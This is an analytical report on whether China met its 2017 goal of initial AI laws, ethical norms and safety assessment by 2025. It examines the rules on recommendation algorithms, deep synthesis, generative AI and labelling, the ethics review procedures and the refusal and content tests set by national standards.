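# China's 2017 goal of initial AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, and how far it was met

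## What the 2017 plan promised and how to judge it

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), on 20 July 2017. The plan, dated 8 July, covers research, industry, training, military use and law, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Its most ambitious goal is to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. One goal for 2025 was to have a first set of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control the dangers of AI systems.

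By early December 2026 China had binding rules on several kinds of AI service but no single statute on AI. Whether it met the 2025 target therefore depends largely on how one interprets the target's imprecise wording.

At a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing on 21 July, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said his ministry had drafted the plan with the main economic planning agency and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. He said the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest leadership body, had approved it. This approval did not make the plan law. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, called it a "wish list" to nudge companies and local governments, as opposed to a central directive. That description fits the industrial goals but fits the legal goal much less well, because companies and cities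 cannot write national law.

### The wording of the target

*Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) translates the two parts of the target as "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems" and "formation of AI security assessment and control capabilities".

What the goal requires depends mostly on three terms in the Chinese original, the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). *Chubu jianli* (初步建立), "initially establish", requires only that the foundations be in place. *Falü fagui* (法律法规), "laws and regulations", combines the word for statutes with a word for lower-ranking regulations. *Tixi* (体系), "system", comes at the end of the list, and it is grammatically unclear whether it applies to the laws as well or only to the policies. If it applies to the laws, a few scattered provisions would not be enough. The second half of the goal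 contains a smaller ambiguity, because *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the English translation by the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, uses "safety".

The plan's targets for 2020 and 2030 help clarify the one for 2025. For 2020, the State Council wanted ethical norms, policies and regulations only "in some areas", and the Chinese term, *zhengce fagui* (政策法规), "policies and regulations", does not include the word for a statute. The 2025 target drops the limit to some areas, includes the word for a statute, and adds both the "system" and the ability to assess and control AI. The 2030 goal is "more comprehensive" laws and regulations. The Chinese phrase, *gengjia wanshan* (更加完善), means more complete or better developed, and does not refer to a single comprehensive AI law, as the English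 might suggest.

Officials said little about this in 2017. Li summed up the 2025 step as breakthroughs in theory and a world-leading level in part of the technology. Wang Zhigang, the science ministry's Party secretary, gave a similar summary in *科技部副部长解读我国首个人工智能发展规划*, an interview with Chen, Yu and Hu for the state news agency Xinhua. He added industry and society but also left out the law. These omissions are mild evidence that the legal goal came second to the economic ones. The plan itself lists the legal goal last of three points under 2025.

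### The ranks of Chinese law

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out three main ranks of national law below the constitution.

Only the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, can pass a statute (*falü*). The Legislation Law is a statute. Only statutes can govern certain matters, including crimes and their punishment and the basic civil system.

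The State Council issues administrative regulations (*xingzheng fagui*), which the premier signs. One example is Decree No. 772, which sets out how to implement the Archives Law.

A departmental rule (*guizhang*) comes from one or more ministries or agencies and ranks below both laws and administrative regulations. The 2023 rules on generative AI are departmental rules, issued by the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC) and several ministries. Such rules are quicker to make than laws because a ministry's own leadership can approve them, while the Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three meetings before voting.

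Ministries can make rules quickly, but the content of those rules is limited. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a departmental rule must implement a statute or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without such a basis, a ministry may not use a rule to reduce the rights of people or companies, add to their duties, or expand its own powers. The State Council's *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定* (2017), which amended its regulation on how ministries make rules, repeats this limit. The CAC therefore cannot create a new duty for AI developers without a basis in a higher instrument, so gaps in the statutes limit what its rules can do.

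The Legislation Law originally gave the power to write such rules to cabinet-level departments and to other regulatory agencies directly under the State Council, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary from a website that follows the legislature. The 2023 amendment made clear that bodies "prescribed by national law" have this power too. NPC Observer's example was the State Cryptography Administration, a Party body with only a nominal state identity. The CAC is also both a Party office and a state agency, so the amendment probably strengthened its legal authority to make rules.

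### Broad, middle and strict readings

The legal half of the target has three possible readings. On a broad reading, any binding AI rules count, whatever their rank. On a middle reading, at least some must be statutes or administrative regulations. On a strict reading, China needed a comprehensive AI law, meaning a single national statute covering AI as a whole.

The strict reading has little support in the text. The State Council never mentioned a unified AI law in the plan. Its specific proposals were for safety regulations on particular uses, such as self-driving cars, which is closer to legislating sector by sector. It also left the "more comprehensive" laws to 2030. The word "system" doesn't support the strict reading either, because Chinese legislators use it for a whole body of law, as in the "socialist system of laws with Chinese characteristics" in the first article of the Legislation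 Law. In 2023 the government announced plans for a comprehensive AI law, but that is poor evidence of what the drafters intended six years earlier.

The broad reading, by contrast, asks for too little. China was already supposed to have regulations in some areas by 2020. If a few binding rules were also enough for 2025, the second step would add almost nothing to the first. A defender of the broad reading could fairly reply that the progress between 2020 and 2025 might lie in coverage rather than legal rank, through rules in more areas, rules that fit together, and a working system of assessment. But the test would then be how much of AI the rules cover, and the existence of some rules would not show whether China had met the goal.

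The case for the middle reading rests on the technical sense of *falü fagui*. Chinese legal drafters keep *fagui* apart from *guizhang*, the word for departmental rules. Article 2 of the *中华人民共和国行政诉讼法* (2017), the statute on suing the government, lists laws, regulations and rules as separate things. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *法规、司法解释备案审查工作办法* (2019), a procedure for reviewing lower-ranking instruments, has a definition of *fagui* that takes in administrative regulations, local regulations and a few other types, but no departmental rules. In this sense a pile of CAC rules, however high, would not amount to *falü fagui*. (A very literal reader could count local AI regulations. The middle reading does not, since the goals are for the country as a whole.)

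Planners, however, are not always so careful. In plans and speeches, *falü fagui* often just means legal rules of any sort. When a reporter asked Li, a vice-minister who had helped to present the plan, about the problems AI might bring, he replied that the plan had a section on *falü fagui* and ethics, and in the next sentence he promised well-targeted *zhengce fagui*. He used the two phrases as if they meant the same thing, even though they separate the 2025 step from the 2020 step.

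But Wang told Chen and colleagues in an interview that the government would speed up work on safety *tiaoli* (条例) for autonomous driving and service robots. Ministries may not give that title to their own rules, so he seems to have had a higher rank in mind, at least for these two items. Roberts and colleagues also read the 2025 step as a promise of real law, a plan to "codify in law" ethical standards for AI. That goes further than the text, because the State Council listed laws and ethical norms side by side and did not write that the norms should become law.

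On balance, the middle reading fits the wording best, mainly because the phrasing changes between the plan's 2020 and 2025 goals. Li's loose usage is a good reason not to be sure of this.

### A checklist from Part V

The target is one sentence long, but Part V of the plan, on "guarantee measures", gives more detail on what the drafters thought AI law and oversight would contain. The table below lists the items an outsider can check.

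| Item | What the State Council wanted | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and criminal liability | Answers on who bears responsibility for AI applications, along with privacy, property and information security | Research only |
| Traceability and accountability | A system for tracing faults and holding someone to account, with clear rights and duties | "Establish" |
| Autonomous driving and service robots | Regulations on safety management | Speed up study and drafting |
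| Code of conduct | Ethical norms and rules of behaviour for the people who design and develop AI products | Draw up |
| Security monitoring and assessment | Early warning, supervision from design to use, test methods and platforms, security certification | Build and establish |

The State Council asked only for research on liability, so the lack of a finished liability regime would not breach the plan. If China does want new AI crimes, only a statute can create them. The English translation by Creemers and colleagues is unclear about the code of conduct because it lists "R&D design" as a separate item. The Chinese text plainly describes a code for research and design staff, which makes it easier to check whether this goal was met.

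Part V has no dates, so a missing item does not by itself show that China missed the 2025 target. The checklist is a guide to what its drafters meant by "AI laws and regulations". They wrote it in 2017 with cars and robots in mind, and their near-term worry was employment. They could not have known that chatbots and image generators would be the urgent problem of 2023. A government that dealt with generative AI first and left robots for later would score badly on this list, even though it may have chosen sensibly.

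### Why the target is hard to score

The State Council set the target and also controlled much of the outcome. It can issue administrative regulations on its own authority and send bills to the NPC Standing Committee, which decides whether to pass them. It could have satisfied the letter of the middle reading at almost any time by issuing one short regulation on AI. Meeting the target would therefore show that the State Council followed through on its plan, more than that it forecast well. If the target was missed, that might mean only that the leadership had changed its mind about the value of early legislation.

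The legal goal also has no numerical target. The State Council did not specify how many laws it wanted, in which fields or of what rank. By contrast, the economic goals in the same step call for a core AI industry of more than 400 billion yuan and related industries of more than 5 trillion by 2025. (The core industry was to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030.) Later documents added some detail on the industrial goals. The introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of the industry ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020, notes "some concrete metrics" in the plan, but that plan was for promoting AI industries and technologies.

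Even the deadline is unclear, because "by 2025" (*dao 2025 nian*, 到2025年) could mean the first day of the year or the last. The last day fits the economic goals better, since nobody can measure an industry's size for 2025 until the year is over. A local government's template for a mid-term report on another plan, the *中期评估报告框架*, is weak evidence for the same reading. It asks for forecasts of indicators for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which treats 2025 as a full working year. The end of 2025 is therefore the fairer cut-off. A cut-off at the start of the year would exclude the AI article that the Standing Committee added to a national statute in October 2025.

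The government could have clarified most of this itself, because in Part VI of the plan the State Council called for annual and phased implementation plans and for annual and mid-term evaluations of progress. It also called for "dynamic adjustment" of the plan in light of results and new technology, so officials could revise a goal along the way. An office in the science ministry was to advance the work, and a committee of experts was to provide advice and assessments. The committee, at least, was formed. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* reports that the ministry announced it on 15 November 2017, with 27 members, most of them academics and five from industry.

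If the evaluations took place, the government does not appear to have published a finding on whether the legal goal was met. Part of the reason may be that the plan put the science ministry in charge of implementation and did not name the CAC, which later led the drafting of most of China's AI rules.

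## The rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI

Between December 2021 and July 2023 the CAC issued China's three main sets of AI rules, covering recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, each jointly with other agencies. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. All three are departmental rules, and Article 1 of each lists the statutes it is based on, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

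### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC issued the first rule, on recommendation algorithms, on 31 December 2021 with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. It took effect on 1 March 2022. The full text is in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Article 2 covers internet services that use algorithms to generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches or dispatch work. These include short-video feeds, shopping apps' search pages and systems that assign orders to food couriers.

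The agencies seem to have written the rules in response to familiar complaints about internet platforms. Providers may not build algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending (Article 8), use them to fake likes or manipulate trending topics (Article 14), or charge people unreasonably different prices based on their habits (Article 21). They must protect the pay and rest of workers who get jobs through an app (Article 20). They must also explain to users roughly how the recommendations work and let them refuse personal targeting or switch the recommendations off (Articles 16 and 17). Controlling opinion matters as much in the rules as protecting consumers. Under Article 11, providers must feature content in line with "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and trending lists.

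DigiChina's comparison of the draft and final texts shows that the agencies added a ban on anti-competitive uses of algorithms but removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

Both later rules rely on the filing duty in Article 24. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". None of the three rules defines these terms, but they roughly mean services through which many people can form opinions or organise. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use and a self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. On paper this is a notification rather than a licence, since the service may already be running and the regulator checks only that nothing is missing. Article 27 adds a security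 assessment for the same providers.

Penalties are small. Where no higher law sets a penalty, Article 31 allows warnings and correction orders, then a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. That fine does not apply to price discrimination or a missing security assessment, for which Article 32 refers the agencies to other laws and rules. The text has no exemption for small companies or research, but it applies only to internet information services, so it does not cover a factory's scheduling software.

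### Deep synthesis

The official text on the State Council's website shows that the CAC and the ministries of industry and public security issued the deep synthesis rule on 25 November 2022, with effect from 10 January 2023. It mainly targeted fake news, rumours and the unauthorised copying of faces and voices. The earlier rule on recommendation algorithms already applied to algorithms that generate content, and its Article 9 required platforms to label any unmarked synthetic material before passing it on. The deep synthesis rule put duties on the companies that make the tools.

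The definition of deep synthesis is very broad. Article 23 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as translated in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes "question-and-answer dialogues" among the covered technologies. The agencies issued this rule covering chatbots five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although it took effect only the following January. The duties fall mainly on service providers and their "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology. App stores must check that a deep synthesis app has made its filing and completed its assessment (Article 13).

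Article 9 requires providers to verify users' identities through a phone number, identity card or similar means, and bars them from letting unverified users publish. Article 10 requires them to review what users type in and what the system produces. Article 14 gives limited protection to people whose faces or voices someone else edits, because the provider only has to prompt the user to notify them and get their separate consent.

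Providers must embed a technical mark in all generated or edited content (Article 16) and add a visible label where the content could confuse or mislead the public, as with chatbot text, cloned voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes (Article 17). For other content, they need only offer users a way to add a label. Nobody may remove or hide the labels (Article 18). *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* treats this two-layer design as the basis of every later instrument on the subject.

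In CYRILLA's translation, Article 19 of the deep synthesis rule requires providers with influence over public opinion, and their technical supporters, to follow the existing filing procedure in the recommendation rule. The deep synthesis rule sets no fines of its own and, under Article 22, leaves penalties to other laws, although Article 21 allows regulators to require a risky service to stop registering users or suspend some functions. The rule has no express exemption for research or internal use.

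### Generative AI

The CAC issued the third rule, on generative AI, on 10 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), six other bodies issued it jointly with the CAC: the economic planning agency, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. It was the first of the three rules that the science ministry, which was in charge of carrying out the 2017 plan, had signed. In official answers to questions about the measures, the government said they were meant to address false information, misuse of personal data, data security and bias. It also described them as a way to promote the technology.

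Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) limits the rules to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Providers include those who offer a model through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their products.

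The new rule mainly adds duties on how companies train their models. The deep synthesis rule required companies only in general terms to manage training data securely and respect personal information. Under Article 7 of the new rule, providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, get consent for personal data where the law requires it, and take effective steps to improve the data's accuracy and diversity. Article 8 adds rules, training and spot checks for people who label data by hand.

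Article 9 of the 2023 generative AI measures holds providers responsible as "producers" of online content, so a chatbot company cannot claim to be a neutral host for its model's output. Providers that find illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter (Article 14). Output must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", and providers must take measures against discrimination (Article 4). During inspections, they must explain their training data and algorithms to regulators (Article 19).

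Article 12 of the generative AI rule refers providers to the deep synthesis rule for labelling requirements. Article 17 refers them to the recommendation rule for filing and adds a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion. Penalties come from existing statutes. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can warn providers, criticise them publicly and order corrections, then suspend the service.

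### What changed between the draft and the final text

The CAC had published a much more demanding draft in April 2023. The table compares the text in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with the final version.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if there is no service to the public (Art. 2) |
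| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Quality of training data | Be able to ensure accuracy and diversity (Art. 7) | Take effective measures to improve them (Art. 7) |
| Users' identity | Require real identity information (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| User data | No profiling, no passing on of inputs unless the law allows it (Art. 11) | No unlawful passing on, no collection of unnecessary data (Art. 11) |
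| Banned output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining (Art. 15) | Correct the model, with no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | For services that can influence public opinion (Art. 17) |
| Fine set by the rule itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None |

The changes to output and training data mattered because no developer could have met the original wording. Language models produce false statements, and nobody can guarantee the truth of an enormous collection of text. A company can meet a duty to take effective measures, though the regulator decides which measures are enough. In *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, the lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) attributed many of the revisions to comments from industry and the public. They expected the new exemption to greatly reduce the burden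 on model development and reassure companies that use AI internally.

It is less certain how much the exemption narrowed the rule. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft applies to research and development as well as to public services. But the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering research, development or use meant to serve the public. On that reading, the final text partly clarified a limit that the draft already had.

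Some of the deletions changed less than they seem to. The agencies removed the identity clause, but Article 9 of the deep synthesis rule still applies to most generative services. Duan and colleagues warned that real-name checks might remain necessary under other rules. The Library of Congress reported that the agencies had removed providers' responsibility for the legality of their data sources, yet Article 7 still requires lawful sources and extends that requirement to foundation models, which the draft did not mention. The agencies also added health to the grounds on which providers must prevent discrimination.

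### Labels and facial recognition in 2025

The three rules required labels but gave little detail on what they should look like or how platforms should check for them. The CAC and three departments under the State Council added these details in labelling measures dated 7 March 2025. A mandatory technical standard, issued on 28 February by standards authorities under the State Council, accompanied the measures. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025) gives 14 March as the publication date for both. Both took effect on 1 September 2025.

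AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets rules for visible and embedded labels. A visible label can be a line of text, a spoken notice or a mark on an image (Article 4). An embedded label sits in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content, and must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item (Article 5). Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and tell viewers that an item is AI-made if the metadata confirms it, possibly AI-made if only the uploader says so, or suspected to be AI-made if the platform finds other traces (Article 6). Users must declare AI-made content when they post it (Article 10). A provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must keep the logs for at least six months (Article 9).

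Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, explained the design of the labeling rules in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, and audio can carry a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Digital watermarks, which are harder to remove, are optional because many small platforms lack the skills to use them. To save costs, the embedded label records only the last platform that distributed the file, and platforms have no general duty to detect AI-made content. These choices make compliance easier but tracing less reliable, since someone can strip a file's metadata or take a screenshot.

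Yu reported that in the first four months, major services added labels to more than 150 billion items and distribution platforms added notices to more than 220 million. The regulator's own preliminary figures show that large companies put the system into operation, but not how well it works, because there is no estimate of how much unlabelled material got through.

The labelling measures rank even lower than the three rules. The agencies issued them as a notice, and Yu calls them a "normative document". Some of the duties may later gain a higher legal rank. In July 2026, after the 2025 deadline, the CAC sought comments on a draft revision of the State Council's rules on internet information services. CCTV News' *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) notes that these rules are an administrative regulation. The draft adds a section on AI that covers labels and recommendation algorithms.

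A separate departmental rule from the CAC and the public security ministry has governed facial recognition since 1 June 2025, according to CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). Under AGORA's *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), organisations must obtain separate consent where they rely on consent, and they may not make face scans the only way to prove identity if another method would work. They must file with the regulator once they store the faces of 100,000 people, but research and algorithm training are exempt.

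### A worked example

Suppose a company launches a chatbot for the Chinese public that also makes images and recommends videos uploaded by other users. The company trained the model itself, and the service is popular enough to influence public opinion. The table lists the company's main duties under the four instruments, abbreviated as "recommendation", "synthesis", "generative" and "labelling".

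| Step | What the company must do | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Use lawful data and improve its quality; train and check human labellers | Generative, Arts. 7 and 8 |
| Put the service online | Complete a security assessment and file the algorithms | Generative, Art. 17; synthesis, Arts. 19 and 20; recommendation, Arts. 24 and 27 |
| List it in an app store | Declare that it offers generative AI and supply its labelling materials | Labelling, Art. 7 |
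| Sign up a user | Verify identity and conclude a service agreement | Synthesis, Art. 9; generative, Art. 9 |
| Answer a question | Take responsibility as producer; show an AI notice | Generative, Art. 9; synthesis, Art. 17; labelling, Art. 4 |
| Make an image | Embed a label; add a visible one where the image could mislead | Synthesis, Arts. 16 and 17; labelling, Arts. 4 and 5 |
| Edit a real person's face | Prompt the user to notify that person and get consent | Synthesis, Art. 14 |
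| Recommend a video | Explain the basic method and offer a way to opt out | Recommendation, Arts. 16 and 17 |
| Host an uploaded video | Check the metadata and warn viewers if it is AI-made | Labelling, Art. 6 |
| Discover illegal output | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report | Generative, Art. 14 |

If the company instead called another firm's filed model through an API, the procedure would be lighter. The local internet regulator registers such applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A chatbot that offers continuing emotional companionship would also be subject to a rule in force since 15 July 2026. That rule excludes customer service bots and work assistants that don't offer such companionship, according to Hong Kong China News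 Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

If the company gives the same system only to its own staff, Article 2 of the generative AI rule exempts it from all of that rule's duties, including those on training data, output and security assessment. The other two rules have no such exemption, but they apply only to "internet information services", and a closed office tool probably falls outside that term. In that case, the labelling duties on providers would not apply either, because they apply only to companies that the three rules already cover.

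General laws on personal data and network security would still apply. An employee who posted one of the tool's images on a social network would have to declare that it was AI-made under Article 10 of the labelling measures. If the company later put the chatbot on its website to answer customers, it would be serving the public, and the exemption would end.

### How the rules compare with the 2017 checklist

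The rules come closest to meeting the checklist's requirement for traceability and accountability, at least for online content. A regulator who finds a fake video can in principle use its embedded label to identify the service that made it, and the provider has clear duties as the producer. The State Council also wanted a way to trace faults, but the rules do much less to provide one. The generative AI rule requires providers to report illegal content and illegal use, but they have no duty to record why a model gave a particular answer.

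The largest gap is AI that does not serve the public. A laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without filing it or having it assessed under these rules. The rules also do not cover factory robots or the driving systems of autonomous cars, because these are not internet information services, although autonomous driving is on the checklist.

The rules also leave open who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system. Under Article 17 of the recommendation rule, a provider whose algorithm has a major effect on users' rights must explain itself and bear liability "according to the law", so the injured person must rely on general law. None of the three rules divides responsibility among the model's developer, the company that runs the app and the user, or specifies who must prove what went wrong. The checklist calls only for research on this question, and a general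 liability regime would in any case need a statute.

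## Ethical norms and safety assessment

The 2025 target included ethical norms and the ability to assess and control the safety of AI. Neither requires a legal instrument of a particular rank, since a committee of experts can write ethical norms and a standards body can write a safety test. China had the norms and a test by the end of 2025, but the test deals mainly with the content that chatbots produce for the public.

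### From principles to a review procedure

In 2018 President Xi Jinping called for the "healthy development" of AI through laws, ethics, institutions and regulations, according to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*. In June 2019 the National New Generation AI Governance Professional Committee, an expert group set up by the science ministry, published eight principles for responsible AI. They include fairness, privacy, controllability and shared responsibility, but come with no procedure for applying them.

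The same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on 25 September 2021. The text, in the science ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), opens by citing the 2017 plan as the reason for the norms. It lists six basic norms: improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. Another 18 norms cover the people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. Those for developers respond directly to the plan's call for a code of conduct.

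CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the document has no enforcement mechanism or punishments. This is a serious weakness in practice, but a poor reason to say China missed the target, because the State Council never asked for penalties.

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology. These had much more political weight than a committee's norms, but the lawyers Gu, You and colleagues (2023) found in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* that the ethics documents of this period were broad and lacked workable detail.

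In 2023, ten bodies, including the science ministry and a commission of the Central Military Commission, agreed trial measures on ethics review. These added an ethics procedure for AI to China's existing list of values. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) dates the text to 7 September 2023 and its publication to 8 October. The measures took effect on 1 December. They cover all of science, from animal experiments to software, and Article 4 names AI alongside medicine and the life sciences as a field where some organisations must set up an ethics committee.

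### The date of the AI-specific measures

On 7 August 2025, the industry ministry and other agencies published a draft procedure specifically for AI, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final version, called the trial measures on AI ethics review and services, takes effect on the day of issue.

Sources give different dates for the measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* gives 20 March 2026. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* gives 2 April, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the ministry's announcement on 3 April. Most likely, the agencies adopted the text in March and released it in April. The law firm Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2026) lists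 it among the new rules for March. All of these dates are after the deadline, so only the draft existed at the end of 2025.

The delay counts only slightly against China in judging whether it met the target. In *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), its explanation of the AI version, the industry ministry describes the 2023 measures as the general rules on who reviews a project, how and by what standards. The AI version adapts the scope, the application papers and the points that reviewers must examine. An AI laboratory in 2025 therefore already had a procedure to follow, though it was less specific.

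### How an ethics review works

Under the 2023 measures, a project needs review if it involves human participants or laboratory animals, or if it could endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The Chinese text counts the use of personal data as involving humans, so the measures cover many AI projects that recruit no participants. The 2026 measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, and add human dignity to the list of concerns.

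The steps below follow the full translation of the 2026 measures in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

1. The project leader applies to the ethics committee of their own university, hospital or company. An organisation without a suitable committee hires an outside service centre. The application describes the algorithm, the data sources, the tests, the expected users, the ethical risks and an emergency plan.
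2. The committee chooses a procedure. An ordinary review needs a meeting of at least five members, drawn from fields such as AI technology, ethics and law. Two members can handle a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. An emergency review should take no more than 72 hours.
3. The reviewers examine six matters: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. Under controllability, they ask whether the system copes with extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation.
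4. Within 30 days the committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it. It can extend the period for complex cases, and the applicant has three working days to appeal.
5. The committee checks an approved project again, normally at least once a year, and can suspend or end it.

Outside experts must also check three kinds of project between the committee's first review and its final decision: systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A provincial authority or a central ministry organises the expert group, which has 30 days to judge whether the first review was sound. Follow-up checks take place at least every six months. Geopolitechs notes that the 2023 measures already required outside experts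 for these types of AI.

A hospital developing software that sets drug doses without a doctor's approval would probably need the expert check. A company developing a popular chatbot might avoid it, because Article 26 exempts projects already subject to filing or approval rules that include ethical requirements. This spares companies overlapping procedures, but leaves much of the ethical scrutiny of chatbots to the internet regulator.

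Ethics review covers some of the non-public AI that the CAC's rules leave out. A laboratory that trains a model only for internal research may still need approval from an ethics committee. However, the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. Not every organisation must have a committee, because the 2026 measures refer to Article 4 of the 2023 text, which requires one only if an organisation's research involves "ethically sensitive" areas. Neither set of measures creates its own fines, so punishment depends on existing statutes.

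The procedure was still new to many organisations in 2026. In May the industry ministry began a pilot programme for AI ethics review in provinces with national AI pilot zones (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). In August it told reporters that it was organising ethics review trials in several cities (Jiang, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026). The ministry would have had less need for trials if ethics review had been routine since 2023.

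### How providers test a generative AI service

Safety assessment has much more exact requirements. In practice, a provider completes the required assessment and filing before it launches a service to the public. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, on 29 February 2024. A national standard built on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, two months before the deadline. The standard is formally a recommended one, but a provider that ignores it would struggle to complete a filing.

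The provider can run the tests itself or hire an assessor. It must first build its own banks of test questions and a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords. The table gives the minimum sample sizes and pass marks in the 2024 document.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable |
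| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to the general questions, answer 15 questions that it should have refused, and still pass. The last test prevents a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, on which the model must be able to give an acceptable answer.

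These are tests with numerical thresholds, which few governments had in 2024. Their main weakness is that each provider writes its own questions, so two companies can report the same score after tests of very different difficulty.

### Filings and enforcement

The CAC counted 302 generative AI services with completed filings by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It has continued to publish new entries through 2026. It lists deep synthesis algorithms separately, and Han Kun's list records the sixteenth batch on 12 March 2026. The counts show that the system works on a large scale, but they are little evidence of safety, since a filing number shows only that a service met the requirements at the time.

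The CAC also looks for services that avoid the system. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, part of its long-running Qinglang ("clear and bright") series. In June it reported that during the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. The targets included face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, unfiled services and missing labels. These figures don't measure how much the campaign reduced misuse.

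### The Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework is non-binding and lists risks with recommended countermeasures. Yuan, Jiang and colleagues count 26 risk items in it in their comparison of Chinese, American and European policy, *中美欧人工智能治理的典型法律政策比较与通用风险治理框架适用*. Some risks come from flawed models, data or computer systems, and others from the use of AI, such as fraud, manipulation of public opinion and discrimination. The list includes the misuse of AI for weapons and other dual-use purposes, and the possibility that future AI systems could escape human control.

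The second version, published in September 2025, discusses these dangers at greater length. It adds a principle on preventing loss of control and warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also proposes grading risks by a system's use, level of intelligence and scale. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* presents both versions as attempts to build international consensus, which may explain why they are broader than the domestic tests.

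### What the tests leave out

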